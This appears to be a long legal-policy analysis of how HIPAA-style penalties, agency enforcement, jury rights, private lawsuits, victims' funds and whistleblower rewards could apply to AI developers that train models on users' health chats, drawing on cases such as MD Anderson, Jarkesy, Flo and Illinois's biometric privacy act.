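Few organizations use this process. Of the nine that OCR penalized in 2024, six waived their right to a hearing. Memorial Healthcare, a Florida hospital system, asked for a hearing over a proposed penalty and then settled for $60,000. Gums Dental Care, the solo dental practice that failed to give a patient her records, went through the whole internal process. OCR sent its notice in March 2022, the judge ruled in September 2023, the board affirmed the decision in March 2024, and OCR imposed the $70,000 fine that October.

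A developer would have far more reason to fight. Most HIPAA fines cost less than a serious legal defense, but the illustrative penalty of $200 million for a million users' chats would justify years of litigation. A developer would also challenge the procedure itself. In its 2026 budget request, HHS proposed combining OCR, the appeals board and two other offices under one official. A developer could reasonably object to the same official overseeing both the investigators and the judges.

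### MD Anderson's unencrypted laptop

The University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center did fight its fine, and eventually won. In 2012 and 2013, a thief stole an unencrypted laptop from one of its doctors, and a trainee and a visiting researcher each lost an unencrypted USB drive. The three devices held information on nearly 35,000 people. OCR fined the hospital $4,348,000, made up of $1,348,000 for failing to encrypt its devices and $1.5 million for each year's disclosures. The administrative judge and then the appeals board upheld the fine.

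In January 2021 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit threw it out as "arbitrary, capricious, and otherwise unlawful". By then HHS had conceded that it could not defend more than $450,000. The court gave four reasons:

- HHS's rule required "a mechanism" for encryption, and the hospital had one. The rule did not require the mechanism to work on every device.
- The rule defined disclosure as releasing, transferring or giving access to information outside the organization. A theft victim has not done any of these things, the court reasoned, and HHS had not shown that any outsider had read the files.
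- HHS had imposed no penalty on other organizations that lost unencrypted devices in similar ways, and did not adequately explain the difference.
- HHS had applied an annual cap of $1.5 million to violations due to reasonable cause, when the statute set a cap of $100,000.

The decision binds courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Elsewhere, OCR still treats data theft as an improper disclosure, as it did with Lehigh Valley and MMG Fusion. Both settled, so no court ruled on the point in either case.

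If a stranger got a patient's record out of a model with a clever prompt, the developer could use the court's reading of "disclosure" to argue that the stranger took the record and the company released nothing. This argument is weaker than the hospital's, because the developer runs the model that produced the text, and giving someone access counts as disclosure. A drafter could avoid the dispute by stating that a model's output is a disclosure by the company that operates the model. Training without permission doesn't raise this problem, because the company itself is using the data.

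The ruling on unequal treatment may matter more. An agency that fines one developer $50 million and gives another only advice must be able to explain why. It would help if the agency published penalty guidelines and its reasons for closing major cases without a fine.

### The right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury in "suits at common law", meaning the kind of case that English courts of law once tried with juries. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used its own judge to fine George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, for securities fraud. In SEC v. Jarkesy (2024), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the amendment entitled him to a jury.

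The Court's main reason was that a civil penalty punishes the wrongdoer rather than restoring what the victim lost, and historically only courts of law could impose such a penalty. The claim also resembled common-law fraud. The Court kept an exception for "public rights", which covers matters such as taxes, immigration and public benefits, but refused to extend it to fraud.

Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling could threaten more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose fines. The next test of the ruling concerned sensitive personal data. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint a total of about $196 million. The FCC found that the companies had failed to protect customers' location data, which they had passed to middlemen who then sold it.

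The companies paid the fines and challenged them in court. The Fifth Circuit threw out AT&T's $57 million fine because the FCC had found the facts and set the punishment without a jury, but two other appeals courts upheld the remaining fines.

On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court sided with the FCC, eight to one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the Court reasoned that an FCC order does not oblige a company to pay. If the company refuses, the Justice Department has to sue within five years and prove the whole case again to a jury, which need not defer to the FCC's findings. The fine earns no interest in the meantime, and the FCC may not hold the unpaid order against the company in other proceedings. The SEC, by contrast, could collect its fines by garnishing wages or taking tax refunds.

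Justice Thomas agreed on the constitutional point but dissented because he would have reimbursed the companies, which had paid believing they had to.

### What this means for HIPAA's penalties

HIPAA's penalties look more like the SEC's than the FCC's, because the administrative hearing settles the matter and no jury ever considers it. Under section 160.424 of the HIPAA rules, HHS can deduct a final penalty from money that the federal or a state government owes the party, such as Medicare payments. If HHS sues to collect instead, the party cannot raise any argument that it made, or could have made, at the hearing.

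The government still has a serious defense in Atlas Roofing (1977), where the Supreme Court let an agency fine employers for unsafe workplaces without a jury because Congress had created duties that did not exist at common law. Jarkesy narrowed that decision but did not overrule it. The duty to analyze security risks has no obvious common-law equivalent, but a ban on revealing medical secrets does, because people could already sue for breach of confidence.

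HHS could also argue that its penalties are part of running Medicare and other public benefits. This argument has some force for a hospital that depends on Medicare payments, but very little for a chatbot company that receives none. No federal appeals court appears to have decided the question for HIPAA.

The November 2025 text of S. 3097 would apply HIPAA's penalty rules, including the rule on collection, to companies with no connection to Medicare. A developer facing a large fine under that text would almost certainly demand a jury trial and would have a good chance of getting one.

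A legislature could avoid the problem in three ways. It could copy the FCC's procedure, so that the agency's order is not binding until the government wins in court. It could let the company choose between an agency hearing and a court, an option that the Congressional Research Service thinks the June decision may support. Or it could have the agency sue in federal court from the start.

Copying the FCC's procedure would keep the agency's expertise, but a company could refuse to pay and wait to be sued. The Justice Department would then have to take the case. FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Opinion on FCC Penalties* notes that the department now shares the decision on how to pursue unpaid fines, and it may have other priorities. Congress could avoid relying on the department by letting the agency's own lawyers go to court.

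A jury could also decide the culpability tier. In Tull v. United States (1987), a water pollution case, the Supreme Court held that a jury must decide whether the defendant is liable but that a judge may set the amount of the penalty. The tier depends on what the developer knew and affects the range of possible fines, so it's unclear whether a judge could decide it under Tull. It would be safer for the jury to decide the tier and the number of people affected, and for the judge to choose an amount within the range.

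One drawback of letting a jury decide is that jurors would have to follow testimony about data filters and memorization tests. Separately requiring developers to keep source records and test their models would make the jurors' task easier.

### The Hims & Hers suit

A July 2026 lawsuit illustrates how American regulators now share this work. The FTC, Utah's consumer protection agency and the people of California, represented by Los Angeles County's lawyer, jointly sued Hims & Hers (FTC, *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief*, 2026). The company connects customers with doctors online and sells them prescriptions for conditions such as hair loss, anxiety and sexual problems.

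The complaint alleges that Hims promised a "private, and secure" service in which only medical staff would see customers' health information, then shared that information with advertising platforms such as Meta and Snap. It also alleges that Hims signed people up for subscriptions without proper consent and made cancellation difficult. Hims disputes the claims.

The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule carries civil penalties, and the agency applied it to GoodRx in 2023 for similar sharing of health data. Venable's *FTC and States Take Action Against Hims & Hers* notes that the FTC left the rule out of its case against Hims. The FTC's argument about the health data is instead that Hims deceived its customers.

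That choice limits the money the FTC can get. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of its general ban on deception. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, its main power to sue also no longer lets it recover money for past violations. Morgan Lewis' *FTC and State Enforcement Action Highlights Expanding Privacy Risks* points out that the FTC's claim for money rests on a separate law about online subscriptions. If the FTC won only on the health data, it could get an order requiring Hims to change its practices, but no payment.

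The states are seeking the fines. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, with no annual cap, and its false advertising law allows up to another $2,500 per violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 10,000 Californians, the maximum would be $25 million under each law. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Sues Hims & Hers for Charging Consumers Without Consent* (2026) lists civil penalties, refunds and the surrender of profits among the state's demands.

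Some of the states' claims about health data do not depend on what Hims promised. California argues that sharing this information without consent violated the privacy right in the state's constitution, and Utah alleges that Hims gave customers no clear chance to opt out. Similar claims could apply even to a chatbot company that openly says it trains on health chats.

### Comparing the enforcers

| Enforcer | Can it fine a first violation? | Who decides a contested case? | Main weakness for cases about models |
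|---|---|---|---|
| OCR | Yes, under HIPAA | HHS's judge and appeals board, then an appeals court | Little technical capacity, and open to a jury challenge |
| FTC | Usually only if the company broke a specific rule | A federal court | No general power to fine, and little power over nonprofits |
| State attorneys general | Yes, under HIPAA and most state consumer laws | A federal or state court | Uneven resources and many separate cases |
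| New AI regulator | If the legislature allows it | Depends on the statute | Several years to become effective |

**OCR** knows how hospitals use records and has applied the culpability tiers for more than 15 years. It can already fine OpenAI or Anthropic for HIPAA violations either commits as a hospital's contractor, so giving it authority over their consumer products would let one agency investigate both kinds of work. But none of its 2024 cases resembles an investigation of training data. OCR must also divide its resources between HIPAA and its other duties. Only three of the ten news releases that HHS listed for OCR between March 19 and July 29, 2026, announced HIPAA settlements.

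The **FTC** has about ten times OCR's budget, though that budget also covers competition law. It has investigated AI companies and ordered several to delete models. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, and CBS News reported that the agency had asked about safety incidents and privacy policies. The FTC brings its penalty cases in federal court, so *Jarkesy* does not affect them.

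Congress could supply the missing fines with one sentence stating that a violation of the new law counts as a violation of an FTC rule, as it did for children's online privacy. The maximum fine would be $53,088 per violation, with no annual cap, and would apply only if the company knew, or had good reason to know, that its conduct was unlawful. Once that was shown, the judge would consider the company's culpability but have discretion over the amount, so a legislature that wanted HIPAA's tiers would have to write them into the statute.

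The FTC Act mostly covers for-profit businesses. A law that relied on the Act's existing scope would not cover a university that trained a model on patients' records, or the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its own language models. The FTC also brings few privacy cases now, and new powers would not change that unless it chose to use them.

State attorneys general have been able to enforce HIPAA in federal court since 2009. They can get an injunction, which OCR cannot, but damages are limited to $100 per violation and $25,000 a year for violations of the same provision. At one violation per resident, a state reaches the cap with 250 residents. If all 50 states sued over the million chatbot users, they could collect at most $1.25 million for one provision in one year.

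In practice the states add claims under their own consumer laws. After the Anthem breach, they collected about $48 million in 2020, three times what OCR had received. States can also settle before OCR does. Inmediata, a clearinghouse in Puerto Rico, left the information of nearly 1.6 million people open on the internet between 2016 and 2019. It paid 33 states $1.4 million and then paid OCR $250,000. OCR did not require a correction plan because the states' settlement already included one.

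State enforcement guards against federal inaction, since 50 attorneys general are unlikely to all lose interest at once. But only a few states have the staff to examine a model, and different states' demands can conflict. One state might order a developer to delete data that another has told it to keep as evidence.

A **new AI regulator** could hire people who understand how models are trained, and it could test models for memorization itself. Because it would also inspect developers for other reasons, such as security, it could find problems that a privacy agency would miss. Its main drawback is that it could take years to start issuing large fines. California voters created a privacy agency in November 2020, and it issued its first large fine, $632,500 against the carmaker Honda, in March 2025. A regulator with a broad remit might also give health records much lower priority than more dramatic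 risks, just as OCR divides its attention now.

### Dividing the work

No single agency has everything the job requires, but the FTC needs the fewest changes. It already investigates technology companies and takes cases to court. Congress would have to give it the power to impose graded fines for first violations, authority over nonprofits, and money for inspections. OCR could help write the rules on what counts as health data and continue to supervise hospitals and their contractors.

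The substitute text of S. 3097 gives HHS and the FTC 180 days to agree on which of them leads. An agreement is easier to change than a statute, which is useful while the technology is changing quickly, but it could leave gaps. If a nurse's prompt and a patient's own chat ended up in the same training run, OCR would have authority over the first and the FTC over the second. The statute should therefore let the two agencies share evidence and bring one case.

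States could enforce the same law, with the same penalty tiers and the power to seek an injunction. They should have to notify the federal agency before they sue, as they do under HIPAA, but they should be able to sue even if the agency does not act. The law would also need a single cap on the total fines from all enforcers, with credit for fines already paid. Otherwise 50 states and a federal agency could each fine a developer the maximum for the same training run.

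## Deciding whether individuals may sue

Under HIPAA's model, victims have no other recourse if the FTC, OCR and the states all decline to act on a violation. Even when a regulator wins a large fine, the money usually goes to a government. A legislator therefore has to decide whether the million users whose health chats a company trained on may sue it themselves. Some privacy laws let people sue, and one of them sets higher damages for more blameworthy violations, much as HIPAA does with fines.

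### Why patients cannot sue under HIPAA

HIPAA never mentions private suits, either to allow or to ban them. In 1997, HHS Secretary Donna Shalala recommended that Congress pass a health privacy law letting people sue over violations, with punitive damages if the violation was knowing. Congress never passed one, and when HHS wrote the privacy rules itself, it concluded that it had no power to create a right to sue.

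The Fifth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to rule on whether individuals may sue under HIPAA, and in *Acara v. Banks* (2006) it held that they may not. Margaret Acara had accused a doctor, Bradley Banks, of disclosing her medical information during a deposition without her consent. Both lived in Louisiana, so a federal court could hear the case only if HIPAA gave her a right to sue.

The court reasoned that only Congress can create a private right to enforce a federal statute, so Acara had to show that Congress had meant to. The text suggested that it had not, because HIPAA regulates the people who hold medical information and does not expressly confer rights on patients. HIPAA also gives enforcement to HHS, and when Congress provides one way to enforce a statute, courts infer that it meant to exclude others.

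Other courts have agreed that individuals may not sue under HIPAA. McGuireWoods' *Affirmed No Individual Private Right Action Under HIPAA* describes a woman who sued the testing company Labcorp because other people at a hospital could see her information. The judge dismissed her claim because only HHS and state attorneys general can enforce HIPAA.

### Negligence suits that borrow HIPAA

The Fifth Circuit told Acara that she could still bring state-law claims in state court. Emily Byrne's case in Connecticut shows how such a claim can work. Byrne had told her doctors' office, the Avery Center, not to release her records to a former partner. He filed a paternity suit and subpoenaed the records, and the center mailed her file to the court without telling her. Byrne said he read it and then harassed and threatened her.

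The plaintiff in *Byrne v. Avery Center for Obstetrics & Gynecology, P.C* (vLex) sued for negligence, which requires showing that the defendant failed to meet a standard of care. She argued that HIPAA's rules on subpoenas set that standard. According to the opinion, the trial court rejected the claim, reasoning that courts cannot supply a right to sue that the legislature deliberately left out.

The Connecticut Supreme Court reversed that decision in November 2014. Proskauer's *What Preemption* (2014) explains that the court held that HIPAA does not block a negligence suit that uses it as the standard of care, relying on HIPAA's preemption provision and HHS's commentary to its rules. When the case returned in 2018, the court recognized a separate claim for a health care provider's breach of patient confidentiality. Connecticut thereby joined New York and Massachusetts (Amarante, Budge and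 DeBarge, *The Connecticut Supreme Court Recognizes a New Cause of Action*, 2018). A jury awarded Byrne $853,000 that December.

Whether a patient can sue depends on the state. *Byrne v. Avery Center for Obstetrics & Gynecology, P.C.* lists similar rulings from Minnesota and West Virginia. In *Joe Carpenter v. Arredondo*, by contrast, the Fifth Circuit said that Texas's medical privacy statute, like HIPAA, rules out private suits.

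These claims fit a hospital or its contractor better than a chatbot company. Connecticut's duty of confidentiality applies to health care providers, and HIPAA sets no standard for companies it does not cover. S. 3097, however, would set new rules for developers. The bill does not mention private suits and leaves stricter state laws in force, so a state court could use those rules as the standard of care. If a legislature does not address private suits, courts will therefore probably allow some, on terms that vary by state.

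### The share that Congress promised

The 2009 HITECH Act gave HHS three years to write a rule under which a person harmed by a HIPAA violation "may receive a percentage" of the fine or settlement (text on govinfo). HHS has never written the rule, so no patient has received a share under it.

GAO, the federal audit office, completed the first step on time with its 2010 letter *Models for the Distribution of Civil Monetary Penalties*, which gave HHS three ways to divide the penalty money: pay each person for proven harm, pay everyone a fixed sum, or combine the two. HHS later planned a notice asking for public views, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *HHS Publishes Advance Notices of Proposed Rulemaking on Accounting of Disclosures*, but still had no rule when it asked for comments in 2022. Its web page on the subject, last reviewed in March 2023, still shows only that request.

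In July 2026 HHS scheduled a proposed rule for November 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes*, 2026). The deadline for the rule was February 2012.

The statute applies the sharing rule only to penalties that HHS imposes after the rule takes effect, so patients permanently lose money with each year the rule is delayed. Victims will never have a claim to any of the roughly $144.9 million that HHS had collected by October 2024.

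The rule is hard to write partly because Congress did not define harm. HHS asked in *Considerations for Implementing the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health* (2022) whether to count emotional distress, whether a risk of future harm is enough, and whether a woman has a claim if a leak of her brother's chart reveals her own illness. HHS also has a conflict of interest, because the payments fund OCR's enforcement and any money that goes to patients leaves less for investigations.

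Even with a finished rule, people who were harmed would receive little under HIPAA's caps. Suppose the chatbot company was careless, and 10,000 of its million users each lost $5,000. If HHS gave them the entire fine of $146,053, each would get $14.61.

### The arguments on each side

Supporters of HIPAA's approach value consistency. One agency can set the standard for an adequate memorization test for every developer at once, while courts in different states might disagree. An agency can also ignore a technical violation that hurt nobody, whereas a lawyer working for a share of the damages has good reason to sue over it if a statute sets damages at $1,000 per person and a million people can claim.

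Opponents of private lawsuits also argue that a developer may search its models less carefully for memorized records if it expects each report of them to become evidence in a class action.

People who want to allow suits answer that an agency can also ignore a serious fault. OCR closes most complaints without an investigation, and American courts generally won't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. OCR's priorities also change. The World Privacy Forum's *WPF Comments re* (2022), a submission to HHS, describes few or no HIPAA penalties at first, then a period of large ones, then smaller ones.

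An administration can also order an agency to stop working. In February 2025 Russell Vought, then acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), told its staff to halt nearly all their work. Private suits continue no matter who is in office, and they can win money for the people who were harmed.

### Graded damages in Illinois

Illinois combined grading like HIPAA's with private suits in its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. The act requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans. A person can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if those are higher. The court can also award lawyers' fees. A company that was not negligent owes no damages, so the act has no equivalent of HIPAA's lowest tier.

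In 2022 a jury applied these grades to BNSF, a railroad that had scanned truck drivers' fingerprints, and found 45,600 reckless or intentional violations, one for each driver. The judge awarded $228 million but later ordered a new trial on the amount, because damages under the act are discretionary and a jury should set them. BNSF then settled for $75 million. Jurors can evidently judge a company's degree of fault, a decision HIPAA leaves to an agency.

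The trouble in Illinois came from how the courts read the rest of the state's biometric privacy act. In 2019 the state's supreme court let a mother sue the Six Flags theme park company over her son's thumbprint without showing that the scan had hurt him. In 2023 it held that each scan was a separate violation, in a case against White Castle, a hamburger chain whose workers scanned a finger to use its computers. White Castle estimated that it might owe about 9,500 workers more than $17 billion. Legislators amended the act in August 2024 to limit each person to one recovery.

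The amendment ruled out the most extreme totals, but a large developer could still owe a lot. If Illinois's rates applied to the million chatbot users, a careless company could owe $1 billion and a reckless one $5 billion. Under the deterrence formula, the right fine was $200 million. A legislature could keep the Illinois structure but set a much lower sum per person.

Victims have received compensation under the act. Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle claims over its face-tagging feature, and about 1.6 million people received around $400 each. In 2025 a judge approved an unusual settlement with Clearview AI, which had scraped billions of photos from the web but lacked the cash to pay. The class got a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million by one estimate, so the people whose faces Clearview copied now profit if it does well.

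### Washington's narrower right to sue

Washington lets consumers sue under its My Health My Data Act, but only through the state's general consumer protection law. They must show an injury to their business or property, so distress alone is not enough. They can recover their actual losses, lawyers' fees, and up to triple damages, though the increase cannot exceed $25,000. The act sets no fixed damages per person.

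Business lawyers expected a wave of suits when the act's main duties took effect on March 31, 2024, but the first did not come until February 2025. In that suit, a woman accused Amazon of using code inside other companies' apps to collect location data, which the act can cover.

A chatbot user would have difficulty showing that she lost property when a company trained on her questions about a rash. She could claim that her data had a market value, but courts have disagreed about that argument. Requiring plaintiffs to show lost property keeps weak cases out but would probably also exclude most of the million users. Nevada passed a similar health data law without a private right to sue, so its residents depend on the attorney general to enforce it.

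### The Flo verdict

The largest test so far concerns Flo, an app for tracking periods and pregnancy. In January 2021 the FTC settled with the company over claims that it had shared users' health data with firms including Facebook and Google, despite promising to keep it private. Flo had to get users' consent in future but paid nothing. Erica Frasco, a user, filed a class action 16 days later.

The trial judge's order in *Frasco v. Flo Health, Inc* (Northern District of California, 2025) describes how the Flo app shared users' data with Meta. New users had to answer a survey about their menstrual cycles and whether they were pregnant or wanted to be. The app included a software kit from Facebook, now Meta, that helps app makers collect statistics. When users answered the survey, the kit sent information about their answers to Meta. Evidence at an earlier stage of the case covered Meta's use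 of such data in advertising and machine learning.

Google and the analytics company Flurry settled before the trial, and Flo settled during it, leaving Meta as the only remaining defendant. After two weeks of testimony and about three hours of deliberation, the eight jurors unanimously found that Meta had violated California's Invasion of Privacy Act, an old wiretapping law. The judge upheld the verdict in September 2025.

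California's medical confidentiality law had proved much less useful. The judge told the plaintiffs that they seemed to have "an insurmountable problem" with that claim, because the trial evidence did not show that Flo was a health care provider or that its users were patients. California had extended the law to reproductive health apps in January 2024, but the claims against Flo concerned data from 2016 to 2019. A drafter who wants patients to be able to sue a chatbot company should not rely on a statute written for doctors or a wiretapping law that may not apply.

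The three settlements total $59.5 million, of which Google pays $48 million, according to the Northern District of California's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlements*. About 12 million people used the app in the period (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Flo App's $56 Million Privacy Settlement Gets Early Nod*, 2026), so the average is about $5 per user. Only people who filed a claim by October 15, 2026, will receive anything.

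The lawyers asked for up to $19,337,500 in fees and $3.6 million in expenses, according to Claim Depot's *Flo Health App $59.5M Privacy Class Action Settlement*. At the final hearing on October 29, the judge said he would approve the settlement but cut the fees by 5%. He complained that the lawyers were "taking money out of consumers' pockets" (Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*). That leaves roughly $37 million for users before administrative costs.

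Meta could owe far more. *Meta Wants to Dodge Billions in Damages in Flo App Privacy Case* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that the plaintiffs want $5,000 for each class member. *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports their lawyer's estimate that up to 1.6 million Californians could claim, so damages could reach $8 billion. The judge does not appear to have set the amount yet, more than a year after the verdict.

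### Testing the arguments

The fear of a flood of claims is partly justified. The HIPAA Journal reports that people have filed hundreds of class actions over tracking tools on websites and health apps. But the number of suits seems to depend mostly on how a statute sets damages. Illinois and California let people collect a fixed sum without proving financial loss, and both have seen a great many suits. Washington requires a loss, and its law drew few suits at first.

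Consistency is a weaker argument for barring private suits. It took 15 years for Illinois's highest court to decide how to count violations, but OCR misread its own penalty caps for ten years, and in the MD Anderson case a court found that it had treated similar hospitals differently. Public cases, which a bar on private suits would not prevent, can also produce enormous penalties. In October 2026 a jury in New Mexico's consumer protection case against Meta found more than 43 million violations, and the company now faces a $25 billion penalty, which it plans to appeal (Compton (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay $25B after jury finds it misled users*).

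The argument that victims get nothing without suits is stronger. Flo paid its users $8 million but paid the FTC nothing. After the attack on Lehigh Valley Health Network, patients settled for $65 million, about 81 times what OCR collected. However, each person often receives very little because class-action settlements are divided among so many people.

| Settlement | Total | Average if everyone in the class had claimed | Lawyers' fees |
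|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook face tagging, Illinois (2021) | $650 million | $94 | $97.5 million (15%) |
| Anthem data breach (2018) | $115 million | $1.46 | $31 million (27%) |
| Google, Flo and Flurry (2026) | $59.5 million | $5 | About $18.4 million (31%) |

Private suits are not much faster than OCR enforcement. Flo's users waited almost six years from the first complaint to the final hearing, and Flo had stopped sharing their data before they sued.

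Openness about mistakes did not bring a surge of lawsuits against the University of Michigan's hospitals, which in 2001 began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues found in 2010 that the monthly rate of lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters after the program began. Claims also fell elsewhere in Michigan in those years, so the program may not explain the whole decline.

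A developer's position is different because a single report could concern a million people. The law could protect the report itself, as Congress did for hospitals in 2005 when it barred plaintiffs from using certain safety reports in court but left the underlying medical records open to them. A similar rule could keep a developer's memorization tests out of private suits if the developer filed them promptly with the agency, while still letting plaintiffs get the training records.

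### What blocks suits against developers

A right to sue would still leave three obstacles in the way of someone whose records a developer misused.

The plaintiff has to show that her record was in the training data. This is fairly easy for a chatbot's own users, because the company has their chats and knows which ones it used, but it can be close to impossible for scraped data. Suppose hackers post a clinic's files online, and a patient's neighbor later learns from a model that the patient has HIV. The model may have memorized the file, found the page through a web search, or inferred the diagnosis from her medicines.

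Statistical tests can estimate whether a model has seen a document, but in 2024 Jie Zhang and colleagues argued that most of them cannot prove it in court. Measuring how often a test gives a false alarm would require an otherwise identical model trained without the document, which nobody has. Long word-for-word copies are better evidence, as are secrets that someone planted at random before training, but few patients will have either.

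A legislature can shift this burden. If the law already requires developers to keep source records, a court could order the developer to search them for the plaintiff's name. If the developer kept no records, the court could presume that her file was in the developer's data if she showed that it was on a site the developer had scraped.

She also needs a **concrete harm** to sue in federal court. The leading case is TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021). The credit reporting company TransUnion had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only those 1,853 could recover damages for the false flags. The other 6,332 could not, because nobody outside the company had seen the alerts in their files.

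Most of the million chatbot users are in a similar position to the 6,332 class members in TransUnion v. Ramirez whose credit files were never sent to third parties. Their chats were used to train a model, but as far as anyone knows the model has not repeated them. Dinerstein v. Google, the suit over the University of Chicago's records, failed for a similar reason. The patient argued that the university had broken its promises to him and that his records were worth money. The appeals court held that a broken contract is not a concrete injury unless it causes actual harm.

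The judge in the Flo case took a broader view, holding that the users had lost control over private information and that this was a concrete injury even if someone later anonymized the data. The users also had stronger facts, because Flo had promised confidentiality and Meta had obtained the information for its own business, while Google had promised the university not to identify anyone. A developer that trains on chats without permission falls somewhere between the two cases, and courts could rule either way.

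State courts do not have to follow the federal rule, and Illinois's courts do not. A state legislature, or Congress, could therefore let people sue in state courts without proving further harm. Developers often move large class actions to federal court, but if they then argue that nobody suffered a concrete harm, the judge has to send the case back to state court.

The last obstacle is **arbitration**, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court. OpenAI's terms for American consumers have required arbitration and barred class actions, with 30 days to opt out. Few people would pay a lawyer to arbitrate a claim worth $50. In AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion (2011), the Supreme Court held that federal law protects such clauses even where a state considers them unfair, so states cannot simply ban them. Congress can limit them, and in 2022 it let people with sexual harassment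 claims ignore arbitration clauses.

Lawyers have partly gotten around arbitration clauses by filing thousands of claims at once. In 2020 a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate individually with more than 5,000 couriers, at a cost of about $9.5 million in fees. Companies have since rewritten their terms to group such claims.

Arbitration clauses bind only people who agreed to them, so they do not stop a patient from suing if her stolen file ended up in a training set and she never accepted the developer's terms. However, she has the most difficulty proving that the file was there. A chatbot user can prove her case easily, but she may have agreed to arbitrate it instead of going to court.

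### Suits only for willful violations

A legislature that wants to allow only some private suits could limit them to HIPAA's top two penalty tiers. The Privacy Act of 1974, which governs federal agencies, has a similar limit. According to GAO's letter, an agency that willfully or intentionally violates the act must pay a person's actual damages, and at least $1,000. The person must first prove some actual damage.

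People can receive less than the minimum damages in a settlement. In 2006 a thief stole a Department of Veterans Affairs computer with information on more than 26.5 million people. The department settled for $20 million, about 75 cents a person, and paid between $75 and $1,500 to those who could prove expenses.

Australia's new privacy tort uses the same kind of limit. Since June 2025, people have been able to sue over a serious invasion of privacy, whether by intrusion or misuse of their information, if the defendant acted intentionally or recklessly. They don't have to prove damage, but the public interest in their privacy must outweigh any competing public interest. Awards for distress and punishment together cannot exceed A$478,550 or the limit for defamation, whichever is greater. In one of the first cases, in October 2025, a Sydney court temporarily restrained a man who was campaigning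 against a property company and its chief executive.

People cannot sue under the Australian tort for carelessness alone, so it would probably not have helped the 223,000 victims of the Australian Clinical Labs hack, whose case involved poor security. The A$5.8 million penalty in that case went to the government.

If individuals may sue a model developer only for recklessness, a plaintiff has to allege it before she has seen any of the developer's messages, and a court may dismiss her case for lack of detail. It would help if she could rely on facts the agency had already found, or on the absence of a test the law required. Her damages should also count toward the single cap on total penalties, so that the developer does not pay twice for the same harm.

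### Suits after a regulator declines

A health data law could also give the agency the first chance to act. Under the Clean Water Act, a citizen must give 60 days' notice before suing a polluter, and cannot sue if the government is already pursuing the case diligently. A health data law could work the same way, but six months' notice would be more realistic, because 60 days is too short for an agency to examine a trained model.

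The False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the federal government, lets a private person sue on the government's behalf. If the government takes over the case and wins, that person gets 15% to 25% of the money recovered. If it declines and the person wins alone, the share is 25% to 30%.

Letting individuals sue on the government's behalf, as the False Claims Act does, would help with the problem of concrete harm. The Supreme Court held in 2000 that someone who sues under that act can rely on the government's injury, so a chatbot user would not need to show her own. Her arbitration clause should not apply either, since the claim belongs to the government, which never agreed to the terms. The main risk is that courts will find such suits unconstitutional. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that they give executive power to people who were not properly appointed, although other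 courts had upheld them for decades.

A right to sue for people whose complaints the agency declines would need a filter against weak cases. Most of the complaints that OCR drops give it no good reason to investigate. If everyone the agency turned away could sue, the courts would get the weak complaints along with the strong ones. The law could require the agency to say whether it declined a case for lack of merit or lack of staff, and allow suits only in the second kind of case.

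### A victims' fund

Federal agencies have already run some funds that pay victims without a trial. GAO describes the FTC's 2006 settlement with ChoicePoint, a data broker that had sold people's credit histories to buyers with no right to them. The company paid $10 million in penalties and another $5 million for victims. The FTC used police information on identity theft to find the victims, then paid them up to $1,500 for expenses and up to $3,060 for lost time.

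The CFPB's fund is a better model for privacy because it pools penalties from different cases. According to HHS's 2022 request, the bureau can use money from one company's penalty to compensate people whom another company harmed. Pooling matters when the violator has little money. MMG Fusion paid OCR $10,000 after a breach that affected 15 million people, which would be too little to compensate them without a pool.

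A fund for the million chatbot users could pay equal shares or pay for proven losses. With $50 million, equal shares would give everyone $50, including the 10,000 people who lost $5,000 each. Paying for proven losses would fully compensate those 10,000, but only if they could show that the model caused their losses. Under GAO's combined approach, the fund could pay a small fixed sum to everyone who applies and more to those with evidence.

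HHS's 15 years of delay also suggest that the statute itself should set the percentage of each fine that goes to victims, so they have a claim from the first fine even if the agency never writes a regulation.

### Rewards for insiders

Employees are the most likely to know that a company trained on chats without permission. HIPAA protects a hospital worker who reports a violation to OCR in good faith but provides no payment for the report. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases above $1 million, and has paid out more than $2 billion.

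Rewards could deter developers more than private suits, because they help uncover violations that no outsider can see. If rewards raised the chance of being caught from one in four to one in two, the fine needed to deter the chatbot company would fall from $200 million to $100 million.

The reward depends on the size of the fine, however. At the False Claims Act's rates of 15% to 25%, an engineer who reported a careless violation under HIPAA's lower caps would get about $22,000 to $37,000, and reporting it could end their career. At the same rates, the reward from a $100 million fine would be $15 million to $25 million.

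Large rewards can also tempt an employee to let a violation grow before reporting it, or to bypass the company's own safety staff. To encourage internal reporting, the SEC treats someone who reports to the company first, and to the SEC within 120 days, as if they had reported to the SEC on the earlier date. A health data law could copy that rule and reduce the reward for anyone who waited without good reason. It would also have to protect insiders who copy files as proof, since the files would contain patients' records.
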